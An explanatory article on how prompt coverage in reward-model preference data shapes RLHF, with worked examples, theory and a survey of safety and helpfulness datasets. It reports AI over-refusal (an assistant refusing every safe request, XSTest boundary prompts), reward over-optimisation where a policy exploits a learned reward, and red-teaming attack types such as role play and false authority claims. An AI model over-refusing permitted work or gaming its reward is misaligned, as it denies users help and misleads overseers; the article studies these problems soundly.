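# Adversarial and Boundary Prompts in Reward-Model Training Data

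## Reward models and the prompts they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI assistant's response to a user's prompt. To create its training data, people or other AI models read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of response they marked, and developers then train the assistant to earn high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because every comparison is based on a particular prompt, the choice of prompts may limit which responses the reward model can score sensibly.

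Suppose a reward model's comparisons all concern everyday requests, such as drafting an email, explaining a tax form or fixing a spreadsheet. If a user asks for help with a crime, the model will score both a short polite refusal and a full set of instructions, because it can score any text, but no comparison in its training data bears directly on which should score higher. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, examined a very similar case. It started from a reward model whose training data contained no requests for unsafe content and whose annotators had ranked responses on helpfulness alone. For prompts that the assistant should refuse, the paper compared the model's scores for a perfect refusal, a badly worded refusal and a reply with the disallowed content, and found no separation between them.

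### From a prompt to a trained assistant

RLHF starts with a set of prompts and a language model that can already follow instructions. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early assistant, on about 33,000 prompts that customers had typed into a test interface or hired annotators had written, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

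For each prompt, the developers sample two or more responses, which differ because a language model picks its words with some randomness. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) advises taking these responses from the model under training or a closely related one, since each family of models has its own writing style.

An annotator then marks the better response, which gives one preference pair consisting of a prompt, a winner and a loser. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking contained six to 36 pairs. "Better" is relative, so the reward model can learn from a pair even when both responses are wrong.

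The reward model itself usually begins as a copy of a language model. Developers swap the part that predicts the next word for a small layer that outputs one number, then adjust the whole network until winners tend to score above losers. Most of them use a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

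P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the gap. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response the annotator chose. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B.

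These probabilities can be quite accurate. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the probabilities matched real choices well, but they claimed this only "on-distribution", meaning on data like the training data.

In the last step, the assistant, called the policy, answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator reviews this step, and its prompts can differ from those used to train the reward model. InstructGPT's policy, for example, trained on a separate set of 31,000 prompts. A reward model may therefore have to score answers to kinds of prompts that its preference pairs never included.

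What happens then follows from the mathematics of the method, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out in their analysis. Rearranged for two responses to one prompt, their formula reads

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

where β measures how hard the training pushes. If the reward model gives a refusal and a harmful answer the same score, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay where they were. An assistant that tended to comply before RLHF would still tend to comply after it. Real training only approximates this formula, and since one network handles every prompt, training on other prompts can shift the odds too.

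### Measuring a reward model

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Random scoring gets 50%. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure in RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs. On older test sets, the highest achievable accuracy is between 60% and 70% because annotators disagree about which response is better (InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time). RewardBench avoids this problem by using pairs with a checkable answer, such as working code against code with a bug, on which a good reward model should be right every time.

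The measure ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5, although the policy will respond very differently to the two. The 50% baseline is also reliable only on a balanced test. One part of RewardBench has 154 prompts that an assistant should refuse and 250 that it should answer. A reward model that always scored the refusal lower would get 62% on the two sets together, even though it could not tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

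### Five kinds of prompt

An adversarial prompt is written to draw out a response the assistant should not give. In a mild example, a pupil tells an AI homework tutor instructed to give only hints, "I'm the teacher, so just show me the answers." Deliberately using such prompts to find a model's faults is called red-teaming.

Boundary prompts sit close to the line between what an assistant should answer and what it should refuse. The best-known collection, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The unsafe prompts change the safe ones as little as possible, so "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) becomes "kill a person". Other safe prompts ask where to buy a can of coke and how to gut a fish. Refusing a harmless request like these because it looks harmful is called over-refusal. *Safety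 for Whom?* (2026) has harder boundary pairs. Both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks for advocacy. A reward model that had only learned a list of dangerous words would fail on these.

Ambiguous prompts are difficult because their meaning is unclear. In an example from *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a user who asks "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" may want a word-for-word translation of the phrase or the name of the flower. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts responses to incomplete requests into those that ask the user a question, those that state an assumption and carry on, and those that don't acknowledge that anything is missing. Annotators could reasonably disagree about which of the first two is better, since they usually didn't write the prompt. Such prompts can also drop out of the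 data before anyone compares responses. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, were instructed to skip inputs where the task was very unclear.

Multi-turn prompts require a response that fits the whole conversation. If a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message and asks for a dessert in the fourth, a walnut brownie recipe is a bad response, even though it would be a fine answer to the fourth message alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that scoring such cases takes attention to consistency and to the use of earlier messages, and that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) say the same of open training data in general in *TurnWise*.

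Multilingual prompts are written in languages other than English or in a mixture of languages, such as a question in Swahili about train times. InstructGPT's data was more than 96% English. Testing was also mostly in English until *M-RewardBench* (2024) introduced preference pairs in 23 languages. Translation provides an unusually clean test, because the better of two answers about train times should still be better in Swahili.

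These kinds of prompts overlap. For example, a hostile user can spread a request over six messages or write it in a language that the annotators did not read.

### Prompts, responses and label rules

Preference data can lack harmful requests, which is a fault of prompt coverage, the range of kinds of prompt in the pairs. Data that includes all the prompts can still fail for either of two other reasons.

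Response coverage is which kinds of response appear with each kind of prompt, and which of them annotators rank lower. Mu and colleagues added human-labelled safety data that included both harmful requests and safe requests that resemble them, and their first assistant refused every safe request in the evaluation. Too few of the safe prompts came with a refusal that annotators had marked as bad, and refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The safety pairs made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. To fix this, the team included a refusal among the worse responses for every safe prompt.

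Response coverage can also fail on an ordinary question. When Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a request to explain American presidential elections, it strongly favoured a fluent, subtly wrong answer over an honest "I don't know". A researcher had written the wrong answer by hand, whereas the training pairs held only text from models, which may explain the error. Multi-turn data has an equivalent gap when the two conversations in a pair differ only in the last reply. Such pairs include long prompts, but they don't compare a conversation in which the assistant goes wrong halfway through with one in which it doesn't.

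The remaining source of trouble is the label rule, the instruction that tells annotators which response counts as better. If annotators compare a refusal with a compliant answer to the same harmful request, the compliant answer may well win under "choose the more helpful", but the refusal wins under "choose the less harmful". When these aims conflicted, InstructGPT's annotators put helpfulness first in labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* states that the second ordering was the one the team cared about. A vague rule leaves the decision to the annotator's own habits. For example, some of OpenAI's annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

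The reward model at the start of this section had two of these faults. Its data had no harmful requests, and its annotators were told to judge responses only on helpfulness. Adding harmful requests under the same rule could have taught it to score the instructions above the refusal. So when an experiment adds harmful prompts and changes the labeling rule at the same time, an improvement in the reward model doesn't show that the prompts caused it.

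### A strong and a weak hypothesis

The strong form of the hypothesis is that a reward model's scores are unusable for responses to kinds of prompts missing from its preference pairs. The weak form is that those scores are worse than they would have been if the data had included such prompts.

If a reward model does well on the kinds of prompt it trained on but has pairwise accuracy near 50% on a balanced test of a kind missing from its training data, that would be evidence for the strong form. The test needs to be large. On 100 balanced pairs, guessing scores between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time, so a score of 57% wouldn't show whether the model was guessing. Accuracy of, say, 80% on a kind of prompt that was absent from training would refute the strong form as a general claim, though the claim might still hold for other kinds.

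Testing the weak form requires two reward models that share a starting language model, a label rule and a number of training pairs, and differ only in whether some of those pairs are of the kind in question. The weak form is supported if the model trained on such pairs is more accurate on new pairs of that kind, and equal accuracy counts against it. The number of pairs has to be the same because extra data of any sort may help. A gap of one point would make the weak form true but hardly worth acting on.

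Accuracy far below 50% is a stranger result. Such scores are useless for training, which fits the strong form, but they aren't random. The reward model is applying something it learned elsewhere that leads it to favor the wrong response. The most likely cause is a conflict between label rules.

A reward model can have learned about kinds of prompts that are absent from its preference data. It starts as a copy of a language model that has already processed an enormous amount of text, including text about crime, text in Swahili and long conversations, and some of what that model learned survives the preference training. Christian and colleagues discuss two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the first gave its top scores to versions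 of "Love" and the second to versions of "Freedom". The starting model may therefore decide the score on prompts that the preference pairs don't cover, and a test on reward models built from a single starting model could come out either way by luck.

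## What the training objective leaves undetermined

Developers train a reward model by making one quantity as small as possible, the average penalty over the N preference pairs in the dataset:

L(r) = (1/N) × Σ −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is a prompt, y⁺ is the winner, y⁻ is the loser, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a score gap of z. The sum includes only prompts from the dataset, so two reward functions that give the same scores on those prompts have the same loss, even if they disagree on every other prompt.

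More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because even infinitely many comparisons leave the reward free to take any value in situations that the compared behaviour cannot reach. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves this for a general model of step-by-step decisions. In a chatbot the prompts are the starting points, so a kind of prompt that never appears in the data is one of these unreachable situations. The paper concludes that when developers learn a reward in one setting and use it in a very different one, the result depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on one solution among many that fit the data equally well.

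Even for prompts in the training data, the loss depends only on the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Scores can rank responses to the same prompt, but nothing in training makes them comparable between prompts. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested comparisons between prompts using similar questions that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. A reward model should score an answer higher with the question it answers than with the similar one. Models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did so 49.4% of the time, compared with 81.7% for people.

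The reward models did hardly better, at 53.6%, when the question stayed the same and the answers differed, which is much closer to what the loss trains them to do. This may be because annotators usually compare two attempts at the same question, so the rejected answer is rarely a good answer to a different question.

### A worked example

Suppose that a response either complies with a request (E = 1) or refuses it (E = 0), and that a request is either harmful (H = 1) or harmless (H = 0). Asking how to reset your own email password is harmless, and asking how to get into your ex-partner's email is harmful. Let the true reward, which the annotators' choices follow, be

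2E − 4HE

Complying with a harmless request earns a reward of 2, complying with a harmful one earns −2, and refusing either earns 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators choose the compliant response over the refusal with probability 0.88 when the request is harmless and 0.12 when it is harmful.

Suppose the reward model has the form w1·E + w2·H + w3·HE, with three weights to learn. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so w2·H is the same for both and cancels, like the added 5 above. The remaining terms are w1·E + w3·HE, so the reward gap between complying and refusing is w1 + w3·H.

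For pairs that compare a compliant response with a refusal, p is the model's predicted probability that the compliant response wins, and p* is the true probability. Over many such pairs, a training step moves w1 in proportion to p* − p and w3 in proportion to H × (p* − p).

With helpful-only data, H is 0 in every pair. Training raises w1 until p matches p*, at w1 = 2. The weight w3 gets no gradient, so it stays at its starting value of 0 however many harmless pairs are added. On a harmful prompt, the gap is then 2 + 0, and the model predicts that the compliant response will win with probability 0.88, when the true probability is 0.12.

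If the training data contains only harmful prompts, H is 1 in every pair, so w1 and w3 always get the same gradient update. Starting from zero, both fall equally until their sum is −2, so each ends at −1. The model then predicts preferences correctly on harmful prompts. On a harmless prompt, the gap is −1, so the model predicts that refusal is preferred with probability 0.73, when the true probability is 0.12. The model over-refuses even though no annotator marked refusal of a harmless request as the better response.

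Training on both harmless and harmful pairs determines w1 and w3. The harmless pairs require w1 = 2 and the harmful pairs require w1 + w3 = −2, so w3 = −4.

| Training prompts | w1 | w3 | Chance that complying wins, harmless prompt (true: 0.88) | Chance that complying wins, harmful prompt (true: 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harmful only | −1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
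| Both | 2 | −4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Training on any mixture eventually gives this answer, but a lopsided mixture takes longer. If 1% of the pairs are harmful, the first training step moves w1 98 times as far as it moves w3, and a run that stops early will leave w3 too close to zero.

The two responses in a harmful pair must also differ in E. If both refuse, E is the same for both, so the pair moves neither weight. The label rule also matters, since judging responses to harmful requests by helpfulness alone pushes w3 towards 0.

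In the harmful-only case, the result also depends on where training starts, because those pairs fix only the sum of the weights. A model that starts at w1 = 4 and w3 = 0 ends at w1 = 1 and w3 = −3, and gives compliance with harmless requests a preference probability of 0.73. This is mostly sensible behaviour, whereas the same data produced over-refusal from a different starting point.

### Three signatures of transfer

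A real reward model doesn't have two hand-picked features. It has a hidden representation, a long list of numbers with which the network summarises a prompt and a response, and a final layer that turns the list into a score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of a response ȳ to a prompt x̄ that the model has never seen:

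change in r(x̄, ȳ) = η × g × ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

Here η is the step size, g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice, h is the hidden representation, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The derivation assumes that only the final layer changes. Razin and colleagues also trained the whole network in experiments, and the results matched the theory's predictions.

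The effect of a harmless pair on a harmful prompt depends on what the pretrained network represents. If its only relevant entry records whether a response complies, training on harmless pairs raises the score of complying everywhere, and the model gives complying with a harmful request a preference probability of 0.88, as in the worked example. If the network has one entry for complying with harmless requests and another for complying with harmful ones, the product is zero and the two responses to a harmful request stay tied.

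Suppose instead that an entry records whether the response suits the request, so that it is 1 both for helping with a harmless request and for refusing a harmful one. Training on harmless pairs alone then makes the model favour refusing harmful requests with probability 0.88, which is correct. The preference data are identical in all these cases.

This gives three signatures to look for when a reward model meets a kind of prompt that its training left out:

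- Pairwise accuracy well below 50% means that a learned rule carried over wrongly, as in the helpful-only case above. Bai and colleagues' below-chance scores, from models that they trained on one type of preference data and tested on another, fit this pattern.
- Accuracy of about 50% means that nothing carried over, which seems to be the situation in some languages.
- Accuracy above 50% means that something useful came from pretraining or from training prompts that resemble the missing ones.

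Accuracy near 50% needs careful interpretation, because an average can hide two opposite results. A model that is right about every weapons request and wrong about every fraud request scores 50% on an even mixture of them, even though much has carried over from training.

Razin and colleagues produced examples of all three outcomes, though by changing the wording of responses, not the kind of prompt. They trained reward models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, where agreement was always the preferred response, and then tested them on paraphrases of the same responses. Ordinary reward models, which have an extra scoring layer, got 100% right. A variant that computes its score from the language model's own word probabilities got about 2%. They also prove that, in a simplified case with one-word responses, this variant's accuracy is exactly 50% on words it never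 saw in training, however long the training runs. Both types start from the same language model and use the same data, so a small design choice was enough to change the signature.

### What low average error guarantees

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs. Lukas (2025), summarizing the co-written paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, explains why a reward model that does well on this check may not lead to a good policy.

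The reward model's training data come from a distribution D of prompts and responses. The model's error is the average distance, under D, between its scores and the true reward, as a fraction of the true reward's range. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The paper calls D safe, for an error limit ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

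If D gives some probability to every possible prompt and response, then a small enough average error ε makes D safe. But the ε that the paper can guarantee is safe shrinks with the probability of the rarest prompt–response pair, and is at most L/√2 times that probability, where L is the regret limit. If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and L is 0.1, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007. A better proof could raise this error threshold by at most a factor of √2. Most possible chatbot responses are much rarer than one in a million, so they would require an even smaller error.

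The negative result requires only a bad policy, with regret of at least L, whose prompt-response pairs have a total probability below ε under D. A learned reward can match the true reward everywhere except on those pairs, where it gives the highest possible score. Its average error stays below ε because the pairs are so rare under D, but the bad policy is now optimal. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that don't overlap, no distribution is safe, because none can give all of them enough probability. Lukas's example is a chatbot that answers dangerous questions with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers are so rare in the training data that a reward model could score them highly with almost no increase in its average error, though this failure comes from unusual responses rather than missing prompts.

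The simplest case is a missing kind of prompt, because D gives it no probability and the positive result doesn't apply. In the worked example, the model trained on helpful-only data has a score of 2E, which equals the true reward on every harmless prompt, so its error on D is zero. The policy that maximises this score complies with everything. If a share q of users' requests is harmful, that policy earns 2(1 − q) − 2q on average, while the best policy earns 2(1 − q) and the worst earns −2q. The policy falls short of the best by 2q, and dividing by the range of 2 gives a regret of q. If 10% of requests are harmful, the regret is 0.1 even though the reward model has no error on D.

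Covering every kind of prompt wouldn't provide a guarantee either. The paper has a version of the theorem for RLHF with the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. This version assumes that every prompt has at least one bad response that the starting model is very unlikely to produce, which is plausible for a language model. Under that assumption, the preference data are unsafe whatever mixture of prompts the developers choose.

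Most importantly, these results assume the worst case. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits the data, however unlikely real training is to find it. The results also assume that the policy is fully optimal for the learned reward, which real training only approaches. Lukas acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case and describes the results as weak evidence that current alignment methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes use.

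### Coverage and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens when a policy's reward-model score keeps rising while people judge its responses to be no better, or worse. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute it to limited coverage in the preference data. Annotators compare responses from the starting model, but the policy soon writes different ones. No reward model matches human judgement exactly, so the best fit to the old responses is generally not the best fit to the new ones. Even unlimited preference pairs from the starting model wouldn't fix this.

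The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model periodically on the same pairs, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy is more likely to write. This improved the final policy on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. It works because a language model gives every possible response some probability, so the old data always contain some pairs to upweight. The method also assumes that the prompts stay the same, so their probabilities cancel out of the weights. If users send a kind of prompt that the training data lack, the weight involves a division by zero, and there is no pair to upweight.

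Other theoretical guarantees have the same limit. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage by the largest ratio of a response's probability under a new policy to its probability under the starting model. If a response goes from one in a thousand to one in two, the ratio is 500. The paper proves that RLHF can find a good policy if this ratio stays moderate for policies close to the starting model. But the ratio is taken only over prompts with positive probability in the data, so the guarantee doesn't extend to absent ones.

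The condition is hard to meet even on familiar prompts. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites training runs by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio exceeded exp(25), about 72 billion.

Over-optimisation takes a while to appear because the policy first has to move away from the responses that annotators compared, but on a kind of prompt missing from the training data, the reward model can be wrong from the first step. For example, suppose an assistant complies with 10% of harmful requests before RLHF, and training multiplies the odds of compliance by exp(β × gap), with β = 1. The true gap of −2 would reduce compliance to about 1.5%, but the helpful-only reward model's gap of +2 would raise it to about 45%.

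### How much pretraining fills in

The theory can't settle how far pretraining fills the gap, because that depends on what the starting network already represents.

The choice of starting network can matter even when the networks differ only in their pretraining seed. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy on the same preference data. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest of the three sizes, their accuracy on helpfulness data averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

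Agreement between reward models doesn't prove that they are right. About 8% of both the winning and the losing helpfulness responses in the preference data were lists, so the data gave no obvious reason to favour lists. Yet around half of the outputs were lists after RLHF with three of the five reward models examined, and with the average of all five.

There is also evidence that pretraining supplies something useful that preference training can damage. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained large reward models on labels from a smaller one, then tested them on other datasets of the same broad type, either helpfulness or harmlessness. In some runs they added a penalty that kept the model's hidden representations close to those of the pretrained network. A large Llama model trained on one helpfulness dataset and tested on another beat the smaller model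 by 8.19 points with the penalty and by 1.46 points without it. But on the same two datasets, a Qwen model trained with the penalty still did 2.61 points worse than the smaller model.

The paper's ceiling is set by large models with correct labels. On average, the models trained with the penalty matched it on data like their own but fell 5.45 points short on the other datasets. Only 0.23 of those points came from the smaller model's imperfect labels. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of prompt coverage, because the datasets also differ in response styles and label rules.

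Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, came closer to isolating the effect of the prompts. They trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles labelled by the same annotators, and accuracy fell. However, a news article is very different from a request for a bomb recipe, and summaries of news articles and Reddit posts are good for much the same reasons.

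## How such prompts are collected and labelled

The way developers gather preference pairs affects how much a reward model has to rely on pretraining when it scores a hostile or ambiguous request. To get hostile prompts, developers pay people to attack a model, have another model write the prompts, or reuse published ones. Ordinary prompts mostly come from logs of real conversations and public collections of instructions, and some developers delete any unsafe requests they find there.

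### Paying people to attack a model

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected their preference data through a chat window. Crowdworkers wrote messages to a language model and saw two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked. In helpfulness conversations, workers asked for help with any text task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In red-teaming conversations, they tried to draw out harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. A conversation usually produced about four comparisons.

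The team gave workers no definition of harm and relied on the workers' intuitions, hoping for variety. When it reviewed its workforce, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the range of attacks depended heavily on what those few people thought to try.

The share of red-teaming fell sharply as the project went on. In the first batch, workers talked to an early model and produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. In the second, an early reward model picked the best replies from a larger number, usually 16, before workers saw them, and workers produced 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming ones. In the last batch, workers talked to assistants already trained with RLHF and produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming ones.

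About 95% of the red-teaming comparisons involve replies from the earliest model. RLHF changes how an assistant replies, and the team kept collecting comparisons of the newer replies on ordinary requests. On hostile requests, workers had hardly ever compared the newer replies, but the reward model still had to score them.

Meta gave its annotators more direction when it built Llama 2-Chat, an assistant released in 2023. Safety annotators wrote prompts by combining a risk category with a type of attack. The risk categories were crime, hateful or harmful activity (such as discrimination or self-harm), and unqualified advice on matters like medicine and law. The attack types included false premises, misspelling, metaphor, role play, appeals to authority and languages other than English. Combining the two lists helps annotators think of prompts they might otherwise miss, such as a medical question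 inside a role play. The safety annotators then compared replies from two versions of the assistant and picked the safer one under written guidelines, while helpfulness annotators worked separately. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in all, collecting them in weekly batches with replies from its latest models.

Annotators also recorded whether each reply was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons, the preferred reply was safe and the other was unsafe. Both replies were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. Only the 18% contrast a safe reply with an unsafe one, the contrast that determined the weight w3 in the worked example. For one experiment, Meta used about 100,000 safety comparisons and 900,000 helpfulness comparisons. If the 18% held there, a safe reply was preferred to an unsafe one in about 18,000 of the million pairs.

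Meta left out every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it expected people to prefer safer replies. This probably removed some plain mistakes. It would also have removed boundary prompts on which the annotator thought the guidelines were too strict, which is where a developer most needs to know what people think.

### Harm categories and separate labels

An annotator who has to give one verdict on a harmful request must weigh helpfulness against harm without being sure how much each should count. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *BeaverTails* by asking for separate verdicts on each.

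A team at Peking University took most of its prompts from red-teaming conversations published by Anthropic, and had Alpaca-7B, a small assistant, write several replies to each. Annotators first checked every question and reply together against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse. A reply counted as safe only if it raised no risk in any category, so a reply to a harmful question could still be safe. Annotators then ranked the replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. The only fixed rule was that every safe reply had to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness. A developer can train a separate reward model on each ranking and decide later how to combine them.

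BeaverTails uses only the first question of each red-teaming conversation, and the prompts average under 14 words. The dataset therefore doesn't show how an attacker can build up to a harmful request over several turns.

Some of the same researchers later had models write most of the prompts. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, wrote guidelines and example prompts for 19 categories of harm, then asked a model for new prompts at three levels of severity. Two models wrote 78% of the 44,600 prompts, and one of them alone wrote 64%. The team also used a model to add background detail, since short prompts tend to resemble one another. Annotators working with AI assistance compared pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also gave a single combined verdict, so the two labelling methods can be compared on the same prompts.

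Generating prompts lets a team fill categories that people rarely write about, but the prompts' variety is limited to what the generating model can produce when imitating a hostile user. Both datasets also start from harm. Neither recipe includes a step for writing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and even the mildest of PKU-SafeRLHF's three severity levels is a harm. A reward model trained only on such prompts would resemble the one in the harmful-only row of the worked example, which learned to over-refuse.

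### Prompts from chat logs, and translation

Logs of real conversations contain requests that annotators might not think to write. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) draws on two public logs. ShareGPT has about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered up to April 2023, and WildChat has a million conversations collected up to April 2024. The team sampled prompts across topics, levels of complexity and languages, had 17 models write new replies, and collected three to five independent judgements on each pair of replies. The dataset has 40,476 pairs.

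About a fifth of these pairs are in 13 languages other than English. Chinese makes up 30% of that fifth, while Indonesian, the smallest, makes up 2%, or about 170 pairs. None are in Arabic or any African or South Asian language. The annotators were fluent in the languages they judged and were told to penalise replies in the wrong language.

Logs also supply long conversations, but the NVIDIA team altered them to keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset. Other models rewrote the assistant's earlier replies, while the user's messages stayed the same. A follow-up message like "shorten the second paragraph" might then refer to a paragraph that no longer exists. Annotators compared only the final replies, so the gap in multi-turn data described earlier remains.

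Translating English pairs and keeping their labels, as M-RewardBench did for its test pairs, is a cheaper way to cover more languages. This works when the reason one reply is better still holds after translation, which it doesn't if that reply was preferred for giving an American hotline number. Boundary prompts often depend on a word with two meanings, such as "kill" in "kill a Python process", and a translator who uses the local word for stopping a program turns the prompt into an ordinary computing question. A translated dataset could therefore have far fewer boundary prompts than the English original.

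### What general datasets leave out

Many developers train reward models on general-purpose datasets that weren't designed to cover hostile requests. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) combines 63,967 instructions from six public collections. Two of these collections contain trick questions, which invite a common misconception or start from a false premise, so the dataset includes prompts meant to mislead a model about facts.

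GPT-4 labelled the data by scoring each reply from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. No score covered harm, so if the 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT included a harmful request, a complete answer to it could earn high marks on all four. The team also added human comparisons to train its own reward model, but used only the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data.

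HelpSteer2 has only English prompts and excludes coding. For its successor, HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used automatic and manual filters to remove prompts and replies with harmful or illegal content, profanity, stereotypes or personal information. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 still picked the right reply for about nine in ten of the safety pairs in RM-Bench, a later and harder test set than RewardBench. These models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, so the missing prompts may have mattered less than for a model without that training.

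The largest public collection is SynPref-40M, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled from more than 40 existing datasets for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). It has 40 million pairs, of which they used 26 million to train their main models. Over 95% are in English and about 2.5% are in Chinese. More than 99% contain a prompt or reply that a language model wrote.

Language models sorted the prompts into 12 kinds of task. Information seeking accounts for 40.4% and coding for 32.7%, and no category is for harmful requests. A question about making a weapon would presumably count as information seeking, so readers can't tell from the breakdown how many hostile prompts the collection has. It has at least some, because the project started from an earlier Skywork set of 80,000 pairs, which according to Wang and colleagues draws partly on WildGuard, a dataset about safety risks and refusals. The models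 also rated 6.2% of pairs as highly controversial. If that estimate holds for the whole collection, about 2.5 million pairs would be highly controversial, more than any of the other preference datasets described here contains.

Liu and colleagues had annotators start with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discard any they couldn't decide. A reward model trained on these human-checked labels then helped judge the remaining millions of pairs, and the pipeline could reverse labels that conflicted with its results. If the human-checked set had few hostile prompts, the reward model could have misjudged many hostile pairs and passed those errors into the final labels.

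The table compares the main datasets.

| Dataset | Where the prompts came from | Preference pairs | Languages | Conversation length | Label rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic data from Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers asking for help or attacking a model | 118,000 helpfulness, 44,000 red-teaming | English | About four comparisons per conversation | More helpful and honest, or more harmful |
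| Llama 2 data from Meta | Annotators, with risk categories and attack types for safety | About 1.4 million | Includes non-English attacks | 3.9 turns on average | More helpful, or safer |
| BeaverTails from Ji and colleagues | Opening questions from published red-teaming | 361,903 for each ranking | English | One question | Separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| PKU-SafeRLHF from Ji and colleagues | Mostly language models | 166,800 | Mainly English | One question | Separate verdicts, plus a combined one |
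| UltraFeedback from Cui and colleagues | Six public instruction collections | 340,025 | English | One instruction | GPT-4 scores on four qualities, none about harm |
| HelpSteer2-Preference from NVIDIA | Mostly chat logs | 9,125 | English | 2.8 turns on average | Better overall |
| HelpSteer3 from Wang and colleagues | Chat logs, with unsafe content removed | 40,476 | English and 13 others | 3.5 turns on average | Better overall, on a six-point scale |
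| SynPref-40M from Liu and colleagues | More than 40 public datasets | 40 million | Over 95% English | Mixed | Guideline that a model writes for each pair |

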